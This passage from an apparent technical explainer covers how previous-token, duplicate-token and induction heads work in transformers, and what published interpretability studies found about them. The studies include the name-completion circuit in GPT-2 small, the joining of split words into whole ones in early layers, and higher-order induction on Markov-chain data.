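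With this change, the models could continue the repetition on sample prompts. On five standard benchmarks, scores for LLaMA-1, LLaMA-2 and Mistral changed by −1.83 to +0.97 percentage points. Yona and colleagues call the changes negligible, although Mistral's scores fell on all five benchmarks, by 0.48 to 1.11 points.

The explanation is incomplete even for LLaMA-2, where repeating some tokens, including "Another" and "dust", does not trigger the neurons. Yona and colleagues also found that the first attention layer works differently in the other models. The evidence across models is therefore stronger for the neurons' role than for why the first layer confuses a long run of repeated tokens with a single token.

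Models can also fall into loops without being asked to repeat anything. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia-1.4B the openings of 16,000 human-written sentences and always selected the most probable next token. The model began repeating itself in 82 percent of cases. They created a second set of prompts that already contained each repeated phrase twice, so that both sets led to the same output. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) studies individual neurons in similar loops.

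Some heads, including 4.4 and 9.9 in the study's numbering, supported the repetition in both sets. Head 8.12 supported it only after the natural openings, and head 10.2 contributed substantially only when the prompt already contained the repetition. Different mechanisms can therefore produce the same repeated text. Mahaut and Franzon measured which next token each head's output favored, not where the head attended, so their results don't show whether any of these are duplicate-token heads.

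## The circuits that previous-token and duplicate-token heads feed

The standard example of how an induction head uses a previous-token head is the name "Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". At "ley", a previous-token head attends to "urs" and adds information about it to the residual stream. When "D" and "urs" appear again later, the induction head's query at "urs" matches that information in the key at the earlier "ley". The induction head therefore attends to the earlier "ley" and copies it, making "ley" more likely as the next token.

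Olsson and colleagues call this K-composition, because the later head's key matrix reads what an earlier head wrote. Let $P$ be the matrix $W_O W_V$ of the previous-token head and $M$ the matrix $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ of the induction head. If we leave out position, layer normalization and all other heads, the residual stream at "ley" is $e_{\text{ley}} + P e_{\text{urs}}$. Its score with the second "urs" is

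$$e_{\text{urs}}^{\top} M \left( e_{\text{ley}} + P e_{\text{urs}} \right) = e_{\text{urs}}^{\top} M e_{\text{ley}} + e_{\text{urs}}^{\top} M P\, e_{\text{urs}}.$$

The last term matches tokens, so it has to be large whenever the same token appears on both sides. This means the product $MP$ must be a same-matching matrix. $M$ alone must not be one, because the head would otherwise also attend to earlier copies of "urs", as a duplicate-token head does.

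The previous-token head therefore has to write "urs" in a different subspace from the one representing the current token. GPT-2 small has room for this because a single head can write to at most 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. The separation also lets the induction head's OV circuit copy "ley" without copying "urs".

The previous-token head doesn't have to be precise. Suppose it gives 0.7 of its attention to the previous token, 0.2 to the current one and 0.1 to the token two places back, and a full match is worth 12 points. Then "ley" scores 8.4, both copies of "urs" score 2.4, and the token after "ley" scores 1.2. After the softmax, the 6-point lead gives "ley" about 400 times as much attention as either copy of "urs".

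### Redirecting head 4.11

The forum post that blurred GPT-2 small's position vectors also tested this role directly. Its prompt led the model to repeat a string of words in which "turtle" followed "ninja". When "ninja" appeared again, the model gave "turtle" a probability of 99 percent.

The author then redirected the attention of head 4.11 so that its output marked "pirate" instead of "turtle" as the word after "ninja". The edit also doubled the head's output. The model now gave "pirate" a probability of 65 percent and "turtle" 26 percent, although the prompt had not changed.

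This is good evidence that later heads use 4.11's output to select what to copy. It doesn't show how much they normally depend on that output, because the edit made it twice as strong as usual and the post reports only one prompt. Other previous-token heads, such as 2.2, still marked the true order, which may be why "turtle" kept a quarter of the probability.

### Induction through a duplicate-token head

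Olsson and colleagues also report evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, which they call pointer arithmetic. Suppose the first "urs" is at position 12. At the second "urs", a duplicate-token head attends to the first and copies that token's position vector, $p_{12}$. The induction head's query matrix turns this into $p_{13}$, which matches the position vector at "ley". This is Q-composition, because the earlier head's output changes the later head's query.

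The mechanism needs position vectors in the residual stream, so it is not available in models that use only RoPE. Its importance in GPT-2 small is uncertain. When Wang and colleagues looked for heads that affect the induction heads in their name-completion task, they found that heads 4.11 and 2.2 act through the keys, but they found no significant effect through the queries.

### Choosing between two names

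GPT-2 small uses previous-token and duplicate-token heads in one circuit to perform the name-completion task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to find the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the difference between the two names' logits, the raw output scores before the softmax. The average difference is 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

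"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the circuit backward from the output using path patching. For one head at a time, it replaced the head's output with the output that head produced on a similar sentence with three unrelated names. It let the change directly reach only selected later components, then measured how far the logit difference fell. The circuit has 26 heads, and the table shows the main ones in the order in which information passes through the sentence.

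| Active at | Heads | Attend to | Contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| "went" (5) | Previous-token: 2.2, 4.11 | First "John" (4) | The identity of the previous token |
| Second "John" (10) | Duplicate-token: 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | First "John" (4) | The location of the earlier copy |
| Second "John" (10) | Induction: 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | "went" (5) | The same location, found by another route |
| Last "to" (14) | Inhibition: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Second "John" (10) | A signal that reduces attention to "John" |
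| Last "to" (14) | Name-mover: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "Mary" (2) | "Mary" as the next token |

On a repeated passage, the induction heads would normally promote "went" as the word after "John". In this circuit, the inhibition heads instead use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how that output is converted for this use.

The inhibition heads give the second "John" about half their attention on average. They don't attend to the first "John", so they have to get its location from what the duplicate-token and induction heads wrote at the second one. This is V-composition, in which an earlier head's output enters a later head's values.

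Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have less focused attention patterns and act mainly through the inhibition heads' keys. They probably help the inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

To check that each head mattered, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with average outputs, then removed groups of heads from the circuit.

| Heads removed from the circuit | Logit difference |
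|---|---|
| None | 2.62 |
| Both previous-token heads | 1.31 |
| All four induction heads | 0.97 |
| All three duplicate-token heads | 0.60 |
| All four inhibition heads | 0.24 |

In the main evaluation, the intact circuit scored 3.10. Removing the duplicate-token heads eliminates more than three-quarters of the logit difference, and removing the previous-token heads eliminates half, so neither route can fully replace the other. Removing the induction heads reduces the logit difference only somewhat more than removing the previous-token heads does, as we would expect if the induction heads mostly rely on the previous-token heads.

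These figures may overstate how much the full model depends on each group, because heads outside the circuit can compensate. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads did the copying instead. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. One set contained both previous-token heads, induction head 5.5 and head 10.7, so the circuit probably leaves out some of the ways the full model does this job.

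### A signal about the name and a signal about its position

The inhibition heads could steer the name-mover heads away from "John" in two ways. A token signal would reduce attention to the name "John" wherever it occurs, while a position signal would reduce attention to the position of the first "John", whatever name is there.

Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by replacing the inhibition heads' outputs on the original sentence with their outputs on altered sentences. One altered sentence, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", keeps the repeated name but moves its first copy. Another, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave", changes the repeated name but leaves its first copy in fourth position. Sentences with unrelated names in the same order provide only the position signal.

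| | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original token signal | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed token signal | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone is enough to make the model prefer "John". Reversing the token signal alone cuts the logit difference by half but leaves "Mary" ahead. The six results roughly fit a sum,

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{tok}},$$

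where each $s$ is 1 for an original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for unrelated names. The average error is 7 percent of the original logit difference. By this estimate, the position signal is more than twice as strong as the token signal.

The two signals probably have different sources. The earlier replacement test showed that the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on almost entirely positional information. The inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so they can read the name itself from there.

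### When both names repeat

Nainani and colleagues tested the circuit on their prompts that repeat both names and on longer ones that mention Mary a third time. The full model did better than chance, and the circuit alone did much better than the model. If the circuit simply suppressed repeated names, it should have failed when both names occurred twice.

| | "Mary" once | "Mary" twice | "Mary" three times |
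|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.48 | 2.12 | 1.23 |
| Original circuit alone | 3.12 | 2.72 | 3.17 |
| Circuit with added connections | not applicable | 1.62 | 0.97 |

The circuit's advantage is an artifact of replacing the rest of the model's activity with averages, as in the earlier example of head 3.0. The averaging cuts off the duplicate-token heads from the later copies of "Mary", so they detect only the repetition of "John", which reveals the answer.

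When Nainani and colleagues restored the connections from the later copies of "Mary", the circuit behaved more like the model. It needed no new heads, only 10 connections beyond the original 110 for two copies of "Mary" and 20 for three. Since the duplicate-token heads treat both names about equally, some other part of the model must determine which one is suppressed.

Part of the decision seems to happen in the inhibition heads. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mainly to the second "John" even in the full model, while head 8.6 splits its attention about equally between the repeated names.

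Nainani and colleagues also suggest that previous-token head 2.2 is a decision point, because it attends much more strongly to whichever name comes first, while head 4.11 treats the two names alike. But the preference of 2.2 seems to predict the opposite of the observed result. If "Mary" comes first, a stronger record of "Mary" should help the induction heads detect her name and lead the model to suppress it, yet both the model and the expanded circuit perform better when "Mary" comes first. The preference of 2.2 is well supported, but how it affects the model's choice is unclear.

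### Using a repeat to select a word

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* examines a task in which a repeated word indicates the answer. For example, one prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the color of the pencil. The study uses the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 small does poorly on the task. It first finds that the name-completion circuit also exists in the larger model.

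In the color task, duplicate-token head 6.4 and induction head 9.3 link the second "pencil" to the first. Three later heads, 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, collect this information at the end of the prompt and direct the copying heads toward "blue". When the experimenters blocked these three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6 to 35 percent, about the accuracy of guessing among the three colors. Blocking randomly chosen heads in the same layers had almost no effect.

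Of the 32 heads important in at least one of the two tasks, 25 are important in both. This count depends on the cutoff, which includes the top 2 percent of heads at each stage. The main difference is that the three collecting heads replace the inhibition heads, so the repeat directs attention toward a word instead of away from one.

The inhibition heads are active in the color task too, but they spread their signal over all the colors. The experimenters forced three of these heads to attend to the two wrong colors. They did the same with a later head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7 percent with all four heads changed, and to 81.5 percent with only the inhibition heads changed. The copying heads attended less to the wrong colors, as expected from the name-completion circuit. This shows that the later part of the circuit works on a new task, but the edit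 requires knowing the answer in advance, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 Medium could provide the right signal itself.

### Copying the record instead of matching it

In induction, the later head matches what the previous-token head wrote and copies the token at that position. A head can also do the reverse, matching the token and copying what the previous-token head wrote. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes this arrangement in a model trained to find paths through trees. The model has six layers with one head each, and it finds the correct path in 99.7 percent of new trees with 16 nodes.

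The prompt lists each connection in the tree as two tokens, a parent node A followed by a child node B. The first-layer head copies information about A to the position of B. To confirm this, Brinkmann and colleagues trained a probe to identify the complete connection from the residual stream at B. The probe's F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it. At A, the score was only 0.19 after the first layer, because the causal mask prevents A from attending to the later B.

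Later heads start from the goal and work back toward the root. Each one looks for the current node B among the children and copies its parent A:

$$\text{induction: } [A][B] \ldots [A] \rightarrow [B], \qquad \text{path-finding: } [A][B] \ldots [B] \rightarrow [A].$$

In the notation used for "Dursley", the residual stream at B is $e_B + P e_A$. A path-finding head matches $e_B$ and copies $P e_A$, so the first-layer head contributes through the values (V-composition), whereas in induction it contributes through the keys.

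Each later layer can move one step up the tree, so a six-layer model can take five steps. To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced each head's output with the same head's output on a different tree, where it should have found the same node. The model performed almost as well as before on paths of up to five steps.

The first-layer head may not be a general previous-token head. The model uses different tokens for parents and children, and the algorithm needs the head to attend to the previous token only at the child tokens. Brinkmann and colleagues say the mechanism has "some similarities" with previous-token heads.

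### Smaller circuits for the same task

A simplified version of name completion requires a much smaller circuit than the one in GPT-2 small. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on sequences such as "John Mary John", with a start marker before the names and another marker where the model must answer "Mary". A one-layer model with one head could only guess between the two names, but one with two heads answered every sequence correctly.

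One of the two heads adds the two names together. The other head's output points mainly in the direction of the right name minus the wrong one, so the wrong name largely cancels when the model adds the two outputs. Neither is a previous-token head, and the model has no counterpart to the separate stages in GPT-2 small.

In this fixed layout, the third name is always the repeated one, so a model can add the first two names and subtract the third without checking whether any tokens match. In a sentence of variable length, the model would first have to find the repeated name. The training set also contained all 60 possible sequences, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model learned a general rule.

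A version with two layers and one head per layer did combine information across layers. Removing the first layer's contribution to the second head's queries reduced accuracy by about 100 percent, and removing its contribution to the values reduced it by 93 percent. Standard induction uses composition through the keys, but removing the first layer's contribution to them reduced accuracy by only 27 percent.

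Adhikari argues that circuits in large pretrained models may be more complex than a single task requires because the models have to do many tasks. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on name completion alone and found that the logit difference rose to 11.56 after 3 passes through the data and 26.83 after 100.

The original heads performed their roles more strongly and additional heads took on the same roles, so the circuit did not become simpler. Chhabra and colleagues found no new mechanism even after the longest training. Once GPT-2 small has heads that detect repeats and record previous tokens, further training on the task seems to strengthen them rather than replace them with a shorter solution.

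## Joining the pieces of a word in the early layers

A tokenizer often splits a word into pieces that mean little by themselves. Local heads help the model work out which word the pieces form, a step called detokenization. Kamoda and colleagues trace the term to a 2022 paper by Elhage and others, who found neurons in early layers that responded to "Libertarian" even though the tokenizer had split it in two.

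Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. The method starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the neighboring pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words become single tokens, while rarer words remain split into several.

The boundaries therefore follow frequency rather than meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama 2's tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", so no piece corresponds to "north" or "east". The same tokenizer uses two tokens for "Hawaii" but four for "hawaii".

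A model can't work out the meaning of "northeastern" by adding up the meanings of its pieces. It has to store an association between the sequence of pieces and the word. Because of the causal mask, only the last piece can attend to all the others, so it is the first position where the model can represent the complete word.

### Why moving the pieces together is not enough

GPT-2 splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens". Suppose a local head at "iens" gives "sap" a share $w$ of its attention. In the simplified notation used for "Dursley", the residual stream at "iens" becomes

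$$e_{\text{iens}} + w\,P e_{\text{sap}}.$$

Both pieces are now in one place, but the model still has to recognize that they belong together. Suppose $w$ is the same for every pair of tokens, and let $r(a, b)$ be any linear reading of this vector when $a$ precedes $b$. Each piece then contributes the same amount whatever its partner is, so

$$r(\text{sap}, \text{iens}) + r(\text{Liber}, \text{tarian}) = r(\text{Liber}, \text{iens}) + r(\text{sap}, \text{tarian}).$$

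No linear reading can be high for both real words and low for both false ones. An MLP neuron can do better because it has a threshold. The table shows an invented neuron that adds $w$ if the preceding token is "sap", adds 1 if the current token is "iens", subtracts 1.5, and outputs zero if the result is negative.

| Preceding token | Current token | $w$ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sap" | "iens" | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
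| "Liber" | "iens" | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| "sap" | "tarian" | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| "sap" | "iens" | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |

In the last row, the right pieces are present, but the head attends too weakly for the neuron to respond. A head whose attention depends on both tokens can therefore do part of the recognition itself.

The first-layer weights of GPT-2 small suggest that some heads attend to earlier tokens that form a word with the current one. Kamoda and colleagues fixed "iens" as the current token and calculated the content-content term of the attention score for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 0.7, "sap" scored highest and "Al" second, forming "sapiens" and "Aliens". In head 0.4, "Liber" scored highest for "tarian".

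Head 0.7 scored 0.88 on their ranking measure, head 0.11 scored 0.81, and head 0.6 scored 0.79. The last two have broad positional kernels, so they would also attend to suitable tokens much further back. Only head 0.7 combines a very high score with a local kernel. The analysis covers only where the heads tend to attend, so it can't show whether the model then recognizes the word.

### Swapping attention and MLP outputs

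*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for a division of labor. Busigin and Pinter split English words that a tokenizer normally keeps whole, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". They could also run the model on the intact word and use that as the reference for success.

Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the residual streams of the split word's last piece and the intact word in the second-to-last layer. It also predicts how often the split and intact versions lead to the same most probable next token. In Llama-2-7B, they did so for 78 percent of splits in the fifth with the highest canonicity, but 24 percent in the lowest fifth.

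Busigin and Pinter then paired splits that worked with splits that failed. In one set, the two words share their last piece. For example, "po" + "or" works (canonicity 0.91) and "err" + "or" fails (0.48). In the other set, they share their first piece, as in "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". They copied one component's output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the result moved toward the successful word. In the table, 100 percent would mean that the failed run then represents "poor" as well as the successful run does.

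| Output copied | Last piece shared | First piece shared |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 1 | 53% | 1% |
| MLP | at most 28% (layer 2) | 53% (layer 1) |

Layer 1 is the model's second layer. When only the first piece differs, information about the difference can reach the last piece only through attention, and copying the attention output has the larger effect. When the first piece is the same, attention writes nearly the same vector in both runs (average cosine similarity 0.95), and copying it changes almost nothing.

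The attention result is convincing. Copying an attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8 percent of the gap. Copying the correct output also raised the model's agreement with the intact word's most probable next token from 3.5 to 27.6 percent, compared with 60.4 percent for the successful splits.

The MLP result is harder to interpret. When the two runs share a first piece, their current tokens differ, so the MLP's output could differ because it contains information about "lder" instead of "od". Copying the output would transfer that information whether or not the MLP had combined it with "fo". Removing the MLP's output in layer 1 lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, but removing it in layer 0, where the last piece had not yet received any useful information about the first, had a similar effect. The drop therefore isn't specific to combining pieces.

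Heads 24, 27 and 28 in layer 1 of Llama-2-7B account for most of the attention effect. Copying their outputs together closes 39 percent of the gap. Nearly all of this comes from the value vectors at the first piece, and copying the attention patterns has a negligible effect. The heads' combined output points only weakly toward the embedding of the intact word, and each head's cosine similarity with that embedding averages about 0.05. The heads seem to supply information about the first piece that later steps use to identify the word.

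### When the whole word becomes readable

Earlier work had placed detokenization in the early and middle layers. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, also split single-token words by hand, then looked for the token embedding closest to the last piece's residual stream. Around layer 15 of Llama-2-7B, the closest embedding was the intact word's more than 80 percent of the time. For 93 percent of words, the intact word's embedding was the closest in at least one layer.

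Words that the tokenizer itself splits have no embedding of their own. For these, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last piece's residual stream into a prompt designed to make the model repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7B reproduced all the pieces in 64 percent of cases. For 23 percent of the words, no layer's vector worked. Those words may have no unified representation, or this prompt may fail to extract it.

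These layers are later than layer 1, but the two studies measure different things. Busigin and Pinter measure when the last piece has received enough information for later layers to finish the word, while Kaplan and colleagues measure when the word can already be read out with a simple comparison or prompt. The information can arrive several layers before it is readable in this way.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested the MLPs by removing outputs that resembled the intact word, which affected about 5 percent of layers for each word. The share of words they could recover fell from 85 to 18 percent for words such as "eating", which is split into "eat" and "ing". Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect. The test is partly circular because it removes vectors that resemble the word and then checks whether the residual stream still resembles the word.

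A second test avoids much of that problem by measuring how well the model can use the result. The researchers split country names into pieces and asked the model for each country's capital. Accuracy was 88 percent with all MLP outputs, 74 percent with a random selection removed, and 41 percent with the outputs that resembled the country's name removed. The MLPs that write the whole word evidently matter to later layers, although the removed outputs may also contain facts about the country.

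As a representation of the whole word forms, the word's pieces become harder to decode. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to identify the current token and its neighbors from the residual stream at a single position. At the last piece of a word or name, the probes' accuracy for both the current and the preceding token drops sharply in the early layers, which does not happen at other tokens.

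Feucht and colleagues call the effect erasure, but a linear probe can also fail because the information has moved to a different direction. If Llama repeats a name like "Dursley" by standard induction, "ley" must still carry some record of "urs" for the induction head to match. The information may therefore still be usable even though the probes fail to detect it.

The effect is also an unreliable guide to which words a model stores. Feucht and colleagues used it to extract Llama-2-7B's vocabulary from 500 Wikipedia articles. Of the sequences they recovered, 45 percent were multi-token words or names, but they found fewer than 2 percent of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8B, only 5 percent of the recovered sequences were words or names. Its tokenizer has four times as many tokens as Llama-2-7B's, so it splits fewer words, and many of the recovered sequences were longer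 expressions such as "gold medalists".

### Neurons that respond to combinations

The invented neuron above responds to one word, but a model has far more words and phrases to recognize than it has neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in Pythia, a family of models with rotary encoding. They chose 21 phrases whose meaning differs from that of their separate words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and looked for neurons that respond to each phrase. For "social security", a neuron had to respond to the whole phrase but not to "social" followed by another word or "security" preceded by another word.

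They found many neurons that made this distinction almost perfectly, but on a much larger sample of text, these neurons also responded to many unrelated word combinations. One such neuron can't identify the phrase alone, but several together can if they respond to few other phrases in common. In Pythia-1B, three neurons in the same layer each responded to "social security" and to a different mix of other phrases. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else.

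Sharing neurons works well here because only one two-token sequence can end at any given position. For example, "social security" and "prime factors" can use the same neuron because they are never both present at the same position.

The weights also fit this account, since neurons in the first quarter of the layers tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases. Like the 1.5 subtracted in the worked example, a negative bias keeps a neuron inactive when only part of its combination is present. The evidence for the phrase neurons is correlational, though. It shows that they distinguish the phrase, but not that later layers depend on them to do so.

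### Longer words and the number of layers

A strict previous-token head moves information one position per layer, so information from the first piece of "northeastern" would need three layers to reach "astern". Busigin and Pinter found signs of such a relay in words split into up to six pieces. In five-piece words, each middle piece passes on information about the first piece over two or three layers, starting about one layer later than the piece before it.

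Long words need fewer layers than they would if information moved only one token per layer. In Llama-2-7B, the last piece had 80 percent of the necessary information by layer 2 for two-piece words, layer 5 for three-piece words and layer 6 for six-piece words. Some heads probably attend to tokens before the previous one, which would let the last piece gather information from several earlier pieces at once.

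Position encoding has a larger effect. The table shows the share of the gap closed when Busigin and Pinter copied the last piece's whole residual stream after layer 1, and the first layer at which copying it closed 80 percent of the gap.

| Model | Position encoding | Gap closed at layer 1 (two pieces) | 80% layer, two pieces | 80% layer, four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Rotary | 83% | 1 | 5 |
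| Llama-2-7B | Rotary | 61% | 2 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Rotary | 52% | 2 | 5 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 51% | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned vectors | 4% | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned vectors | 2% | 7 | 17 |

All six models with rotary encoding reached 80 percent by layer 3 on two-piece words, while the five with learned position vectors needed 5 to 10 layers. GPT-J and GPT-Neo are useful to compare because they share a tokenizer and training data, although GPT-J is more than four times as large.

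Busigin and Pinter suggest that a rotary head can pick out the preceding token in one step, whereas learned position vectors require several layers of preparation. They did not test this explanation, but it agrees with what is known about individual heads. Gemma 7B has a sharp previous-token head in its first layer. Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small, which uses learned position vectors, appears to depend on several earlier layers. BLOOM's intermediate position also makes sense, given the limits of ALiBi's bias.

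Based on GPT-2 small's weights, Kamoda and colleagues suggested that the first of the model's 12 layers might contain the main mechanism for joining the pieces of a word. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, however, almost none of the necessary information has reached the last piece after two layers. GPT-2 small may be different, or the affinities in its first layer may only begin a longer process.

### When the preceding token belongs to another word

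In the sentence about Mary and John, a pure previous-token head at "went" brings in information about "John". These two tokens don't form a word, so some mechanism has to keep the model from treating "John went" as one. Kamoda and colleagues describe this mechanism as a missing "switch" and leave it to future work.

Attention may be part of the switch. Kaplan and colleagues measured how strongly Llama-2-7B attends to the preceding token from the last piece of 5,571 two-piece words from Wikipedia, with single-token words as a control. In the first two or three layers, the last piece of a split word attended to the first piece considerably more than a whole word attended to the word before it. In later layers it attended less than the whole word did, because attention within split words fell by up to 90 percent.

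Some heads, called subword-merging heads, seem to specialize in collecting information from earlier pieces of the same word. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls them subword joiner heads and says researchers first found them in translation models in 2019. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) looked for them in Llama-2-7B by estimating how much each head's output contributes to the residual stream on 1,000 sentences of web text.

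Ferrando and Voita counted a head as a previous-token head if more than half of its influence came from the previous token in at least 70 percent of cases. Subword-merging heads were those that carried information between pieces of the same word but did not meet this definition. Both kinds were among the most important heads in their layers. The merging heads were all in the lower part of the network and mattered only at later pieces of a word, which is consistent with their acting as a switch. These results are estimates of how much each head contributes. Ferrando and Voita did not remove the heads to test whether the model would then fail to recognize words.

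A head in an early layer could recognize a later piece of a word from the token itself. Many tokenizers, including those of GPT-2 and Llama 2, include the preceding space in the token that starts a word, so "or" as a separate word and "or" at the end of "poor" are different tokens with different embeddings. A query could therefore increase attention to the previous token when the current one has no leading space. Token frequency could be another clue. Head 0.7 of GPT-2 small gives more attention to rare tokens whatever the current token is, so common words like "the" tend to receive less. The correlation between a token's frequency and the part of the score that doesn't depend on the current token is −0.68.

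But a switch based only on word boundaries would be too strict, because the model also benefits from combining complete words, as in "social security" and "Peter Jackson". Attention to the previous word is also useful when there is nothing to combine, because induction heads need a record of which token came before. More plausibly, attention favors tokens that are likely to belong together, and the MLPs respond only to combinations they have learned. Information about "John" would then still reach "went", but few neurons would respond to the pair as a unit.

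Busigin and Pinter provide some support for this with a control experiment on ordinary word pairs. Copying the layer-1 attention output from "the cat" into "a cat" closed 6 percent of the gap between them, compared with 51 percent for split words on the same measure. The preceding token therefore has much less influence through layer-1 attention when it is a separate word. The experiment doesn't show whether the heads attend to it less or later components make less use of the information the heads copy.

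The failed splits show that the model does not always join the pieces of a word, even when the right pieces are present and no space separates them. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model continued almost as it did after the intact word. When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". A tokenizer that has a single token for "advanced" would not normally produce the second split, so the model had little chance to learn it.

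Words split by hand are therefore useful for testing the mechanism, but they are an imperfect substitute for the rare words and names that tokenizers actually split. Busigin and Pinter's method can't cover those rare words and names, because they have no single-token version to compare against. The 12 models they tested also date from 2019 to 2024, so the division between attention and MLPs remains untested in the largest recent systems.

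## Heads that combine several preceding tokens

Neighboring tokens do more than identify words. They also help a model decide which earlier passage in a prompt resembles the current one. An ordinary induction head matches only the current token, so it treats every earlier copy of that token alike, whatever came before it. Consider this sequence:

a b b a b a a b b a b

A model can predict the next token by counting which tokens followed earlier copies of the sequence's ending. The table shows how these counts change as more tokens have to match.

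| Tokens that must match | Earlier cases | Followed by "a" | Followed by "b" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| "b" | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| "a b" | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| "b a b" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The favored token changes from each row to the next. After "b" alone, "a" is more common, but that count combines two contexts. The token "a" followed "b b" both times but followed "a b" only once in three. A longer match separates these contexts but leaves fewer cases to count, and the last row has only one.

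In a Markov chain of order $k$, the probabilities of the next token depend only on the previous $k$ tokens, so $k$ is the right number to match. Researchers train small transformers on sequences that each come from a different random chain. The model can't memorize so many sets of probabilities and has to estimate them from the prompt:

$$\hat{P}(s) = \frac{\text{number of times } s \text{ followed the last } k \text{ tokens}}{\text{number of times any token followed them}}.$$

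Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, note that a version with smoothed counts is the best possible estimate for such chains. If every set of probabilities is equally likely in advance, smoothing adds one to each count, so the estimate for "b" after "a b" is 3/5 instead of 2/3. (An n-gram usually includes the predicted token, so an order-2 model uses trigrams.)

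### One head for each offset

Rajaraman and colleagues define a $k$th-order induction head as one whose attention is highest exactly at the positions where the preceding $k$ tokens match the last $k$ tokens of the sequence. In one example, a second-order head attends equally to positions 3, 6 and 9, which hold "b", "a" and "b". Averaging over these positions gives "b" a probability of two-thirds.

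For this to work, the key at each position must contain the $k$ tokens before it, and the query must contain the current token and the $k-1$ tokens before that. The residual stream already holds the current token. The simplest design therefore has $k$ first-layer heads with offsets from 1 to $k$, each writing to its own subspace. If $x_i$ now stands for the token at position $i$ and $T$ is the last position, a second-layer head can add up the matches:

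$$\text{score}_{T,i} = c \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[x_{i-j} = x_{T-j+1}\right],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise. With $c = 5$ and $k = 2$, the three full matches in the example receive 99.3 percent of the attention. Each position where only one token matches receives 0.2 percent.

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) give explicit weights for the case of order-1 Markov chains, which needs two layers with one head each. They also trained attention-only models on order-2 chains. A model with three heads per layer predicted almost as well as possible, while models with a single head did no better than matching one token.

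This suggested that longer contexts require more heads. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a two-layer attention-only model needs at least $k-2$ heads in the first layer to implement a $k$th-order induction head, assuming that first-layer attention depends only on position. This assumption nearly held in their trained models for order 1, but attention varied more with the tokens at higher orders.

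The heads don't have to correspond to offsets one to one. Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, prove a similar result for attention with linear biases like ALiBi's, using a mask that prevents tokens from attending to themselves. Every such head favors the previous token, so no single head can attend mainly to the token two places back, but a combination of heads can isolate it.

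Suppose head A attends only to the previous token, while head B gives weights of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009 to offsets 1, 2 and 3, and so on. Subtracting 0.9 times A's output from B's leaves ten times as much weight on offset 2 as on offset 3. The model would then have information about the token two places back, although neither head has a high offset score at offset 2.

With $H$ heads, the approximation error is at most $(C/H)^q$ for any chosen whole number $q$. The constant $C$ can grow in proportion to the number of tokens matched, so longer matches may need more heads. The proof does not cover rotary encoding.

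### Looking further back with more layers

Extra layers can replace extra heads, because a chain of previous-token heads in successive layers, like the relay in long words, reaches one token further back with each layer.

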